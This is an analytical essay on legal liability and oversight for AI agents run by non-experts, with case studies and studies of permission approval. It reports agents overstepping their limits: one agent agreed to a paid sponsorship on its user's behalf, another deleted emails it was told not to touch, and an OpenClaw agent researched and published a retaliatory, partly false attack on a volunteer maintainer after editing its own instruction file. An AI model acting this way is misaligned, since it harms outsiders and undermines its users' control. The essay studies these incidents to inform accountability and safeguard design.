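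Regulation E also covers only accounts that people hold mainly for personal or household purposes. Even if the bicycle shop were American, the regulation would not cover its payment account, so the shop would have to recover its €6,400 from the customers who received it.

Card companies can offer more protection than the law requires. In 2026, American Express announced that it would verify the identity of certain AI agents when they make purchases and protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. Normally, the customer has to pay when an agent overspends. The change may also encourage the company to keep unreliable agents out, because it would have to pay for their mistakes. But the offer is limited to certain agents and eligible customers, and someone who has assembled a workflow from OpenClaw and a few downloaded skills is unlikely to be using an approved agent.

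Visa and Mastercard have been moving towards giving each agent a token, a stand-in for the card number that can carry its own limits. A token is a better precaution than an instruction in a prompt because it can block a payment above the limit, leaving no charge to dispute. But neither a token nor the American Express guarantee would have stopped Heyneman's agent from agreeing to the sponsorship by text. Lee, whose platform made that possible, told CBS News that he was not comfortable letting agents shop for him and his company did not recommend it.

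### Yao's three kinds of interaction

The rules on authority and payment mostly determine what the user owes the outsider. Yiheng Yao of Stanford University wants courts to ask where the agent departed from the job and who should have stopped it. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their plans mesh. Each person's plan includes the other's part, and each adjusts to what the other does. Yao does not think an AI agent really shares a plan, but it imitates a partner well enough for users to relax, and trouble starts when its steps no longer fit the user's plan.

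Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. Joint planning, the second in the table, takes two forms.

| Interaction | Human comparison | Where liability tends to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: the person controls every step | None needed | The maker, if the tool is defective or lacks a proper warning |
| Joint planning: the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the method | Client and independent contractor | The developer or deployer, if the agent could take high-risk steps without limits |
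| Joint planning: the agent gives advice and the person carries it out | Professional and consultant | The professional, if the program showed its uncertainty; the developer, if it hid it |
| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it | Employee on a "frolic" | The developer, under strict product liability |

The advice category covers the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), who filed court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Yao's example of drift comes from lawsuits over companion chatbots, in which a program allegedly began to encourage self-harm without the user asking for it. One incident can also pass through several categories, as Yao finds with an agent that published an attack on a software maintainer. A court should therefore classify the harmful step rather than the whole incident.

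To do so, it would answer four questions from the log, which records instructions, messages, tool calls and approvals. Based on press reports, the answers for the Davos case would be roughly as follows.

1. Did a person set an overall goal? Heyneman did, by asking for a speaking slot or meetings.
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? It seems so. The agent searched, texted, negotiated and accepted a sponsorship in order to get him on stage.
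3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions the user had granted? Texting was. Agreeing to pay $31,000 probably was not.
4. Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? Yao counts a step as high-risk if it is irreversible, affects other people, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's ordinary environment. This one had legal consequences and affected the organisers.

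Under the second answer, the case is not drift, because the sponsorship was an unauthorised way to reach an authorised goal. If the agent had instead rented a stand at a trade fair in Dubai, no sensible chain of steps would have linked the rental to Heyneman's request, and Yao would call it drift. The fourth answer does not classify the case, but it means the agent should have stopped to ask.

Yao then turns to the law on contractors. An employer who controls how the work is done is generally liable for an employee's wrongful acts in the course of that work. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for an independent contractor's methods. Heyneman resembles a client in this respect, because he specified a result but did not choose the contacts, the negotiating position or the terms. Yao would not automatically leave the loss with him, and looks to whoever gave the agent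 its abilities. Shortwave could be liable if Tasklet allowed the agent to negotiate and agree to payments without spending caps, limits on its authority or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts or payments.

Yao's framework shifts much of the case to what Shortwave let Heyneman's program do, whereas the electronic transactions law starts with what the program did in his name.

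I find the framework more useful for a dispute between Heyneman and Shortwave than for one between Heyneman and the organisers. The contractor rule covers accidents and other wrongs, not promises. Lawyers and auctioneers are often independent contractors, yet they routinely bind their clients to deals. A claim against Shortwave is also harder than the comparison suggests, because Heyneman's loss was purely economic, and courts often leave such losses to the contract between the parties.

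The control test can also work against careful builders. Someone who types "deal with refund requests" controls only the goal and so looks like a client, while an owner who writes two pages on how to handle each refund looks more like an employer. Yao reduces this problem by counting it against users when they knowingly grant broad authority, but unless courts give that factor real weight, builders would be safest giving the vaguest instructions.

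It is also less clear who is to blame when the builder has assembled the workflow. Yao places liability on the developer or deployer who created the agent's "unconstrained capability space". On Tasklet that is mostly Shortwave, but on OpenClaw it may be the builder, who connected the accounts, downloaded the skills and left the permissions open. The framework helps a lay builder most when a company has made these choices for them.

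### Contractor or instrument

The obvious objection to treating an agent as a contractor is that a contractor can be sued. A plumber who floods the flat below owes a duty of care, may carry insurance and can go bankrupt. The neighbour loses little by being unable to sue the client, because they can sue the plumber instead. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) finds that OpenClaw fits the traditional pattern of agency strikingly well: the user sets the goal, OpenClaw is free to choose the method, and the consequences arise in the user's name. Yet OpenClaw cannot be sued and owns nothing. If the law releases the user as a mere client, the injured person may be left with no contractor to sue.

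DeMott's view also contradicts Yao's treatment of drift. Like Mallesons, DeMott rejects the comparison between a malfunctioning program and an employee on a frolic, so the user remains responsible for the program. Desai and Riedl likewise regard AI agents as fundamentally software, and would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, not as rules to apply to the agent. The threat of being sued or losing work keeps a human contractor careful, but Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not be effective for agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and on a large scale.

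Yao can reply that the framework compares the program to a contractor only to find out who controlled the method. It then sends the claim to the developer, which, unlike the program, has assets and can owe duties. An American court did something similar in *Mobley v. Workday*. It allowed discrimination claims to go ahead against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers.

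Under the instrument view, the maker may be liable too. If a ladder collapses under a painter and lands on a passer-by, the painter may be liable, but so may the company that made the ladder. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply this to agents for a practical reason, because users may be unable to recognise a defect, or to change the program if they do. They also note that a user can still be negligent in choosing or supervising an agent, and they give the providers' argument that a provider cannot anticipate every use of its product and so fears a risk it cannot calculate.

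This reply works for the developer's liability, but it does not justify releasing the user from claims by outsiders. A stranger who reasonably relied on a message from Heyneman should not have to find out which San Francisco company made his software. It would be fairer to let the stranger claim against Heyneman for whatever contract or negligence law allows, and then let Heyneman claim against Shortwave for the part of the loss that a better design would have prevented. Yao's four questions are most useful for that second claim.

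### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao turns the framework into a standard of care for developers, with four requirements. The agent must describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. It must show its sources and how uncertain it is when it gives advice. It must periodically check during long tasks that its work still matches the user's goal. And whoever controls the logs must keep them in a form that reveals tampering. A judge could check for these features without understanding how the model works.

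Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask for approval before some commands and network requests. Yao observes that these checks respond to technical danger, whereas a legal commitment can be technically trivial, as it was in Davos, where the agent made it in a text message. A spending cap would not have stopped it, since no money moved, and software that looks for payments might not flag "yes, that works for us". Lee told the Times that users should let a bot draft any number of emails but check each one before it is sent. That would have worked, but Heyneman would have had to wake up for every message or wait until morning.

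A user who knowingly switches off the checks takes on more of the blame under Yao's standard, but this does not excuse every design. A user who lets an agent send replies, for example, has not given it permission to invent accusations about people. Yao admits that the standard needs testing, partly because users may get into the habit of approving everything.

On a hosted platform, the company that holds the logs is also the likely defendant, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against it if logs are missing. The same rule could hurt an OpenClaw user, whose logs are on their own computer and who may have deleted them to save space.

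An easier precaution for deals like Heyneman's would be for the platform to add a line to every message the agent sends, stating that the sender is an AI agent and cannot agree to anything that costs money. The Future of Privacy Forum discusses a similar idea, signalling an agent's authority to outsiders. Shortwave could write the line once for all its users. With that line in place, the businessman in Switzerland would have had to wait for Heyneman to wake up and decide for himself.

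## An agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer

A few weeks after the Davos case, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on the programmer Scott Shambaugh. Unlike the organisers in Davos, who knew whom to bill, Shambaugh had no idea whose agent it was.

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Maintainers decide which outside contributions to accept, mostly in public on GitHub, a website that hosts code. In February 2026 Shambaugh rejected a contribution from an account called MJ Rathbun. The agent behind the account looked into his past work and published a 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice.

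### The rejected contribution

The agent had replaced a slow function with a faster one in three files. Its own log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), records a time saving of 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh explained in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had found this improvement himself and written it up as a first task for new programmers, which took him longer than making the change would have. Matplotlib also requires human involvement in new code contributions. Shambaugh closed the agent's request with a note that the task was for people. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding, whoever wrote it.

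According to the log, the agent next searched Shambaugh's profile, a step listed under the heading "Research the target", and found at least seven accepted contributions of the same kind. It wrote a post contrasting his accepted 25% improvement with its own rejected 36%, published it through GitHub's free web hosting and linked to it under the closed request. Willison (2026) quotes the accompanying comment: "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

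Later that day the agent published a "truce" and apologised for its "inappropriate and personal" response, according to Longterm Wiki. The original post later disappeared or was renamed, according to the wiki, though Shambaugh noted that it was still up after the apology. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally when people had followed a link straight to its blog.

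### What the operator had set up

The agent's operator came forward in mid-February with an unsigned statement. The agent ran on OpenClaw in a sealed-off virtual machine with its own accounts, so it could not reach the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It scheduled its own times for checking messages, finding projects and answering comments. The operator's training is unknown. Running a virtual machine takes some technical skill, but anyone could have written the agent's instructions.

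Those instructions were in a file named SOUL.md, which describes an OpenClaw agent's character. This one described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and "everything else is fair game". The agent could edit the file. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and standing down had appeared, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

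By the operator's account, supervision consisted of replies five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had asked it to blog often because posts were a way to follow its work without getting messages, so strangers could read each post before the operator did. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. When the agent reported the criticism, the operator told it to "act more professional", then left it running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

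Shambaugh mostly believes this account. He gives a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. His best evidence is that the agent's user account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. That is good evidence that a program was running, but the operator could have messaged it at any time, and only the operator has the full log.

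### Publication, fact and fault

To win a defamation case under American law, Shambaugh would have to prove that somebody published a false statement of fact about him, was at fault in doing so, and damaged his reputation.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) defines publication as communicating a statement to anyone other than the person it concerns. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime and only that person reads the accusation, it has not been published. The agent's post clearly meets the definition because it was on a public website. The operator had not seen the text but had supplied the website and told the agent to write for it. This is similar to a newspaper company publishing articles that its owner never reads.

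Showing that the post contained a false statement of fact would be harder. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that a statement on a matter of public concern must be provably false to create liability, at least where the media are involved. A speaker can still be liable for a false accusation that begins with "I think". The post was correct that Shambaugh closed the request because an AI had made it. In its log, the agent attributed his decision to "ego and insecurity". A court would probably consider this guess about his motives an opinion because readers could see the facts behind it.

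Shambaugh's strongest basis for a lawsuit is whatever the agent made up. He wrote that its posts contained "obvious factual hallucinations", but he would have to identify each false sentence and show that it damaged his reputation, which a wrong date would not do. Much of the post, though unpleasant, might have been lawful even if a human had written it.

The degree of fault Shambaugh must prove depends on whether he is a public figure. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the latest Restatement of defamation law, which requires at least negligence about whether the statement was false. Public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. The operator could argue that Shambaugh was a public figure in the debate over AI-written code, but that argument looks weak because he had closed a routine request and became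 well known mainly through the attack. Even a private person must usually show actual harm if he proves only negligence and the subject is of public concern. Shambaugh wrote that his quick public reply had worked "for now", which would reduce any damages.

Using an agent also makes fault harder to establish. The agent had no beliefs about whether its words were true, and the operator had not read them. An operator can't doubt a statement they haven't read, so under the actual malice test they are safest knowing as little as possible, as would have been true for Andrew in the gym case. Treating the agent as an employee doesn't solve this. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) points out that an employer answers only for a wrong the employee has committed, which can depend on the employee's intentions.

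The case against the operator is stronger once the agent had reported the criticism. According to *Law Proofing the Future*, the existing rules depend on a person's design error, or on what the person knew while continuing to publish, regardless of whether a person or a program composed the statement. In the passages Shambaugh quotes, the operator never says when they first read the post. If they read it on the first day and recognised the accusation as false, leaving it online would look much worse than failing to check it before publication.

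### Ayres and Balkin's objective standard

Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), had already warned in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that if liability depends on intention, people may escape it by using programs that have none. They propose objective standards, which concern what a reasonable person would have foreseen or done, whatever the defendant actually thought. A court could presume that people intend the foreseeable results of their actions, require reasonable care, or, in some areas, impose strict liability.

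Ayres and Balkin want the law to focus on the people and companies that design, deploy, offer and use AI. For defamation, they prefer to compare the program to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist. The actual malice rule exists to keep fear of lawsuits from silencing people on public questions, and a program has no such fear.

On these facts, an objective standard gives fairly good grounds for holding the operator responsible. The operator could have kept posts as drafts until somebody approved them, since reading 1,100 words takes about five minutes, or could have blocked posts that named individuals. By 2026 it was common knowledge that language models invent facts. This agent had a public blog, a file that encouraged it to stand its ground, and orders to answer critics without asking first. A reasonable person might not have predicted an attack on a matplotlib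 maintainer, but could have expected false statements about somebody.

The operator's best defense is that even Shambaugh found the instructions remarkable mainly for being ordinary. They contained no trick to get around a model's safeguards, and OpenClaw's standard file already encouraged agents to have opinions and be resourceful. A lay builder could easily have kept similar lines because they seemed to describe a good assistant, so the file's wording is a weak basis for blame. The decision to let the agent publish without review is a stronger one, because understanding it takes no technical knowledge.

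For a private person like Shambaugh, though, Ayres and Balkin's theory changes little, because negligence is already an objective standard. It would matter more if the agent had attacked a senator. At present, the senator would have to prove that somebody knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, so an operator who hadn't read it would probably win. Under a standard borrowed from product liability, the senator could win by showing that the operator had taken unreasonable risks.

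That would help victims, but it would also make political speech riskier for people who use agents to publish it. An operator can be frightened into silence even though a program cannot. The workshop report describes a view that such speech deserves protection because it is useful to readers, whether or not anyone intended it. A court that accepted this might keep the actual malice rule for criticism of politicians even when a program wrote it. The Supreme Court's free speech decisions would probably prevent lower courts from abandoning the rule on their own.

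### Fault in the agent's design

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would use the agent's own characteristics to find out who was at fault. They would treat its pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of the care people took. They would then map how developers, deployers and users contributed to the harm, and divide responsibility among them. Ayres and Balkin would instead look directly at what each of these people should have done.

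The Rathbun agent left plenty of such evidence. Its log has a heading "Counterattack" and lists "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. The safeguards were little more than a request not to be an asshole. But the log is no more reliable as an account of motives than what Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin. The commands and their times show that the agent searched for Shambaugh and then published the attack, but they don't show who wanted it published.

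In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would let courts treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, depending on a list of factors. An actual malice claim could then rest on the agent's behaviour, even though no person had malice. This seems harsh on a lay builder, who might have to answer for a deliberate smear after being careless at most.

Liability is also hard to assign because nobody can say whether the operator or the agent wrote the important lines in SOUL.md. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that when human and machine contributions are this hard to separate, the law should stop trying and use strict or no-fault liability in the industries concerned. Shambaugh would then not have to prove who wrote the lines. But the Supreme Court ruled out strict liability for this kind of speech in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), so such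 a scheme would face a constitutional challenge in the United States.

A claim against a model provider would face obstacles even sooner. Shambaugh wrote that ChatGPT and Claude refuse such requests on their own websites, which suggests that a provider could have prevented the post. But the operator used several models, and nobody else knows which one wrote the post. Providers could also cite *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) as precedent. In that case, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim over an invented embezzlement accusation, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors and the one journalist who saw the accusation did not believe it. Readers of the Rathbun blog, however, had seen no such warning, and some believed the post.

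OpenClaw's developers are easier to identify, and they could have required approval before an agent published anything about a named person. Yao would blame them for that omission, and would also blame the operator for any autonomy the operator knowingly granted. Software can detect a command that publishes a web page more easily than it can detect a defamatory sentence. Holding every new page for approval would have stopped this post, though it would interrupt someone who blogs through an agent a few times a week.

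### Finding the operator

All these theories assume the victim can find someone to sue. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) summarises a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who regards enforcement as the real problem. A corporation, a Hindu idol or a river can have legal personality because it acts through human officeholders whom a court can locate, question and replace. An AI agent may have no identifiable person behind it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists this agent's deployer as unknown.

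A second AI-generated falsehood about Shambaugh that week ended very differently. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the attack in an article that included quotations an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. Ars retracted the article and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh took this as evidence that accountability still works when readers know whom to be angry with.

The operator was anonymous to the public, but several companies probably held clues.

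| Who may hold records | What the records could show | Why they may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, host of both the code and the blog | Email address, login times, IP addresses (numbers that identify an internet connection) | The email address may be a throwaway |
| Model providers | Names, payment details, perhaps recent prompts | Outsiders don't know which providers to ask |
| A cloud company, if the operator rented the virtual machine | Payment details, logins | The machine may have been on the operator's own computer |
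| Internet provider | The customer behind an IP address | Many providers delete these records within months |

OpenClaw's developers may have had no useful information about who ran the agent, because people can run the program on their own machines without opening an account. GitHub's terms require a human to set up an automated account and take responsibility for it, but anyone with a working email address can register.

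In America, a court could order these companies to disclose what they hold. The process would go roughly like this.

1. Shambaugh sues an unnamed "John Doe" and asks the judge for permission to gather evidence before the defendant has appeared.
2. He serves a subpoena, a demand for evidence backed by the court, on GitHub. GitHub notifies the account holder, who can oppose it without giving a name.
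3. The judge decides whether the claim is strong enough to justify unmasking the operator.
4. If GitHub has only an IP address, Shambaugh repeats the process with the company that controls that address.

The third step is the most demanding. Many courts follow *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), in which a New Jersey court required the claimant to quote the exact statements and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the claim against the speaker's right to anonymity. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court excused a claimant from proving actual malice at this stage, since that is nearly impossible without knowing who the speaker is. Shambaugh would still need to identify a sentence that is provably false and not just opinion. His claim is weak on that point, which could keep him from learning the operator's name.

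A suit for damages against GitHub would be unlikely to succeed, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what others post. Another federal law, the Stored Communications Act, lets companies give private litigants account details but usually not the contents of messages. It is unsettled whether the act covers prompts sent to a model. Many states allow only a year to sue for defamation, and for this post that year ends in February 2027.

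Few lay builders would be this hard to find. Someone who pays for a hosted platform by card and connects a personal email account leaves their name with at least two companies. The operator of MJ Rathbun had kept the agent separate from their own accounts, a sensible security precaution that also makes an operator harder to trace. Someone who runs an open model on a home computer leaves even fewer records, because no model provider has an account in their name.

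### Linking an agent to a person

Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make operators liable and let victims trace an agent to its owner, with platforms required to enforce them. Alan Chan and colleagues suggested something similar before OpenClaw existed. Their paper *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) examined identifiers that would show which agent was involved in an interaction, along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. Senator Mark Warner's draft bill includes a registry.

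A label that says only "AI agent" would warn readers but leave a victim with nobody to contact. A public register of owners would give victims someone to contact, but it would also show strangers who was using an agent to ask about an illness or look for another job, and a single leak could expose millions of people. It would also invite retaliation. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he did not want a witch hunt.

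As a middle course, the host could verify the owner's identity and keep the name sealed until a court asked for it, much as a number plate identifies a car without displaying the driver's name. This would still affect anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, explaining that authors may have good reasons to hide their names, including fear of retaliation. A dissident who publishes through an agent has the same reasons, and sealing the name protects them only while the host is secure and the courts are fair.

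People who intend harm would also avoid the system by using stolen identities or hosts in countries without such rules. It would work best on careless owners who are not trying to hide, a group that probably includes most lay builders.

For them, a way to get messages to the operator may be more useful than the operator's name. GitHub could require every automated account to have a verified human contact, forward urgent complaints to that person and suspend the account if nobody replied within a day. The operator could have stayed anonymous, but Shambaugh's complaint would have reached a person who could take the post down, instead of an agent that had been told to reply on its own.

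## What studies show about whether lay builders can foresee and supervise

MJ Rathbun's operator missed the obvious precaution of reading the posts before they went online. Most precautions are harder to think of, and a warning helps only someone who can understand it. Researchers have tested how well people foresee and respond to such dangers, but more often with programmers than with people without engineering training.

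### "If this, then that"

Lay builders were automating their homes and accounts long before AI agents existed. The best-known service, IFTTT (short for "if this, then that"), lets people link a trigger to an action. For example, a rule can post a message to Twitter when a fitness tracker records 10,000 steps. These rules involve no AI model and work the same way every time, but people often misunderstand them.

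For *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy in Trigger-Action Programming* (2015), Huang and Cakmak asked 42 online workers to build rules for an imaginary smart home. Just over half had never programmed, and most of the others had done so only a little. One task was to have the heating on when it was below 40°F outside and off otherwise. Thirty-three people wrote a rule to turn the heating on, but only six also wrote one to turn it off. In another task, they had to send themselves an email on days when they got to work by nine. Half wrote "If I arrive at work and it turns 9:00 am", which works only if they arrive at exactly nine.

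Both rules sound right in ordinary English, so the builder has little reason to check them. A platform's designers can see the same mistake in thousands of accounts and add a question such as "What should happen when it warms up?"

Other rules do what the builder wanted and are still risky. *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues, 2017) analysed 19,323 rules that IFTTT users had shared online. It looked for secrecy violations, in which private information reaches a wider audience, and integrity violations, in which outsiders can set off something that only the owner should control. About half of the rules had at least one potential violation. One rule published every new phone photo on Flickr, which might be fine on a road trip but would also publish a photo of the owner's passport.

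That figure overstates the danger, partly because the method treated users' cloud folders as visible to other people. *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* (Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues, 2020) examined 732 rules that 28 people had installed. A similar automated analysis flagged 57% of them. When the researchers considered each rule in context, just over 3% could realistically leak something harmful and 8.6% posed a serious integrity risk. The users were mostly unworried, even after the researchers explained the possible harms.

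These users came from home automation forums, so they probably knew more than most lay builders. Still, their lack of worry seems largely justified, and a court should not treat every theoretical flaw in an automation as carelessness. The findings are less reassuring about risks to other people, because many of the rules monitored family, friends or neighbours, who may not have known they were being monitored.

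### A safety kit for OpenClaw

An OpenClaw agent can do much more damage than an IFTTT rule, and most of the security advice about it is for experts. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) sorted the dangers into seven groups, from excessive permissions to runaway bills, and wrote plain-language precautions for each. They also built Aegis4All, a skill that checks an installation when the builder types "safe check". It gives a score out of 100, adds safety rules to the agent's files and explains how to fix the problems it finds.

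The researchers first tried it on two computers, where the scores rose from 58 to 76 on one and from 62.5 to 76.5 on the other. Ten volunteers with no programming or system administration experience then used it. All ten completed the scan and made at least one fix. Six made all the fixes, and all six were among the seven who said they had a basic understanding of the instructions. The other three found the instructions confusing. The volunteers' average confidence in configuring an agent rose from 2.4 to 2.9 out of 5, which was still the lowest score among the eight things the questionnaire measured.

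This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the study had only ten participants and no comparison group. The score measures how closely participants followed the skill's own checklist, not whether they had fewer accidents. The added rules are only instructions to the model, not enforced confirmation steps. Aegis4All also did not move OpenClaw to a user account with fewer permissions, because the move would have shut down the agent, so the builder has to do that by hand.

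Some of the advice depends on reliable tools as well as a capable builder. Zheng and colleagues recommend installing skills only from ClawHub and scanning them first. But they also cite an analysis of 67,453 skills in which more than 80% of those flagged as malicious were flagged by only one of three scanners, and a builder without technical training can hardly be expected to work out which scanner is right.

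Builders also can't easily choose a safer product by comparing what developers publish. The AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 leading agents in 2025, found that most developers shared little about safety or testing. Even when a developer discloses a problem candidly, a lay builder may not see it. Anthropic, for example, had described Opus 4.6's tendency to work around obstacles, but the description was in a long technical report.

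### Why people approve almost everything

If builders cannot foresee a problem, a confirmation step might still let them stop it. Most of the data on this comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, whose largest group of users works in software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate does not prove that people have stopped reading them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Although some of them may just have wanted a different approach, people seem more willing to reject a description of the whole job than a single command within it.

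Supervision also changes with practice. In early 2026, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reported from Anthropic's data. Among the most experienced users, the share was over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the same data. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% compared with 5% for beginners. They may have learned when to step in, or they may have become complacent and then had more to interrupt. The figures cannot settle which explanation is right, because they do not include the number of harmful actions people missed.

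Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the testers were more used to such commands than most lay builders would be.

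Real complaints are consistent with these findings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and counts the user's review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request did not make the consequences clear. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but can start a script that does almost anything.

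Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar requests, especially under time pressure. A long record of approvals may therefore result from tiredness or a deadline rather than trust.

### 113 people and an overeager assistant

Clearer wording would solve only part of the problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested plain-language requests on 113 American adults without professional software backgrounds. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the position of a lay builder.

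Yan compared three ways of controlling a simulated assistant, which participants supervised through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

| Who decides | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Average time spent |
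|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person sets rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who set rules chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Writing the rules may have made them feel protected, but "ask" only postponed the decision until they were busy with something else.

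The model correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three that the user needed.

Some of the approvals were reasonable. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many real travellers would welcome. Twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to explain. Nobody's real money or files were at risk, and the session took about 11 minutes, so the study cannot show how people behave after months with an agent. The gap between the rules and the model's review was also not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. But even with clear requests, and never more than 18 of them, people let through at least four in ten of the actions they had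 not asked for.

### Would expertise have saved Summer Yue's email?

Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, couldn't control the OpenClaw agent in her inbox, so it seems unfair to expect more of a shopkeeper. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, made a similar point at a technology conference in Barcelona, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). Crawford used "accountability laundering" to describe companies blaming the algorithm when something goes wrong.

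In posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explained why her instruction failed. She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens a long conversation to fit the model's limit, and her instruction was lost. The OECD reports hundreds of deleted emails, while the AI Incident Database records only that the agent tried to delete them.

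Yue took more care than many lay builders would. She first tested the agent on a small inbox, and she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in its files. But she wrongly assumed that the test would predict what happened on a large inbox. She called this a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident.

Knowledge of OpenClaw would have helped her more than knowledge of AI safety research. Someone who understood compaction, the program's shortening of long conversations, could have let the agent read the inbox but not delete from it, or required approval in the program's settings. A lay builder is much less likely to know about compaction. OpenClaw's developers did know about it, and could have kept safety instructions out of the part that the program shortens.

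In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first round. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% in the second. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed.

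Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, and even advanced programmers fixed only 57%. These groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many mistakes people fixed.

People don't necessarily need to understand code to direct an agent well, if they understand the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which a model judged how well users knew the task and whether they succeeded. People who seemed to be novices at the task had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those at intermediate level and above. Software workers succeeded only slightly more often than people in other jobs (30% against 26%). A bicycle shop owner who knows which refunds are valid may therefore direct an agent nearly as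 well as a programmer could. But these figures don't measure whether people noticed when the agent did something besides what they wanted.

### Designs that did better

The automated check in Anthropic's experiment did far better than the testers, and it did not get worse as the number of requests grew. It can block an action itself, whereas the model in Yan's study could only pass the decision to a person. When Claude Code's check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user.

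Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

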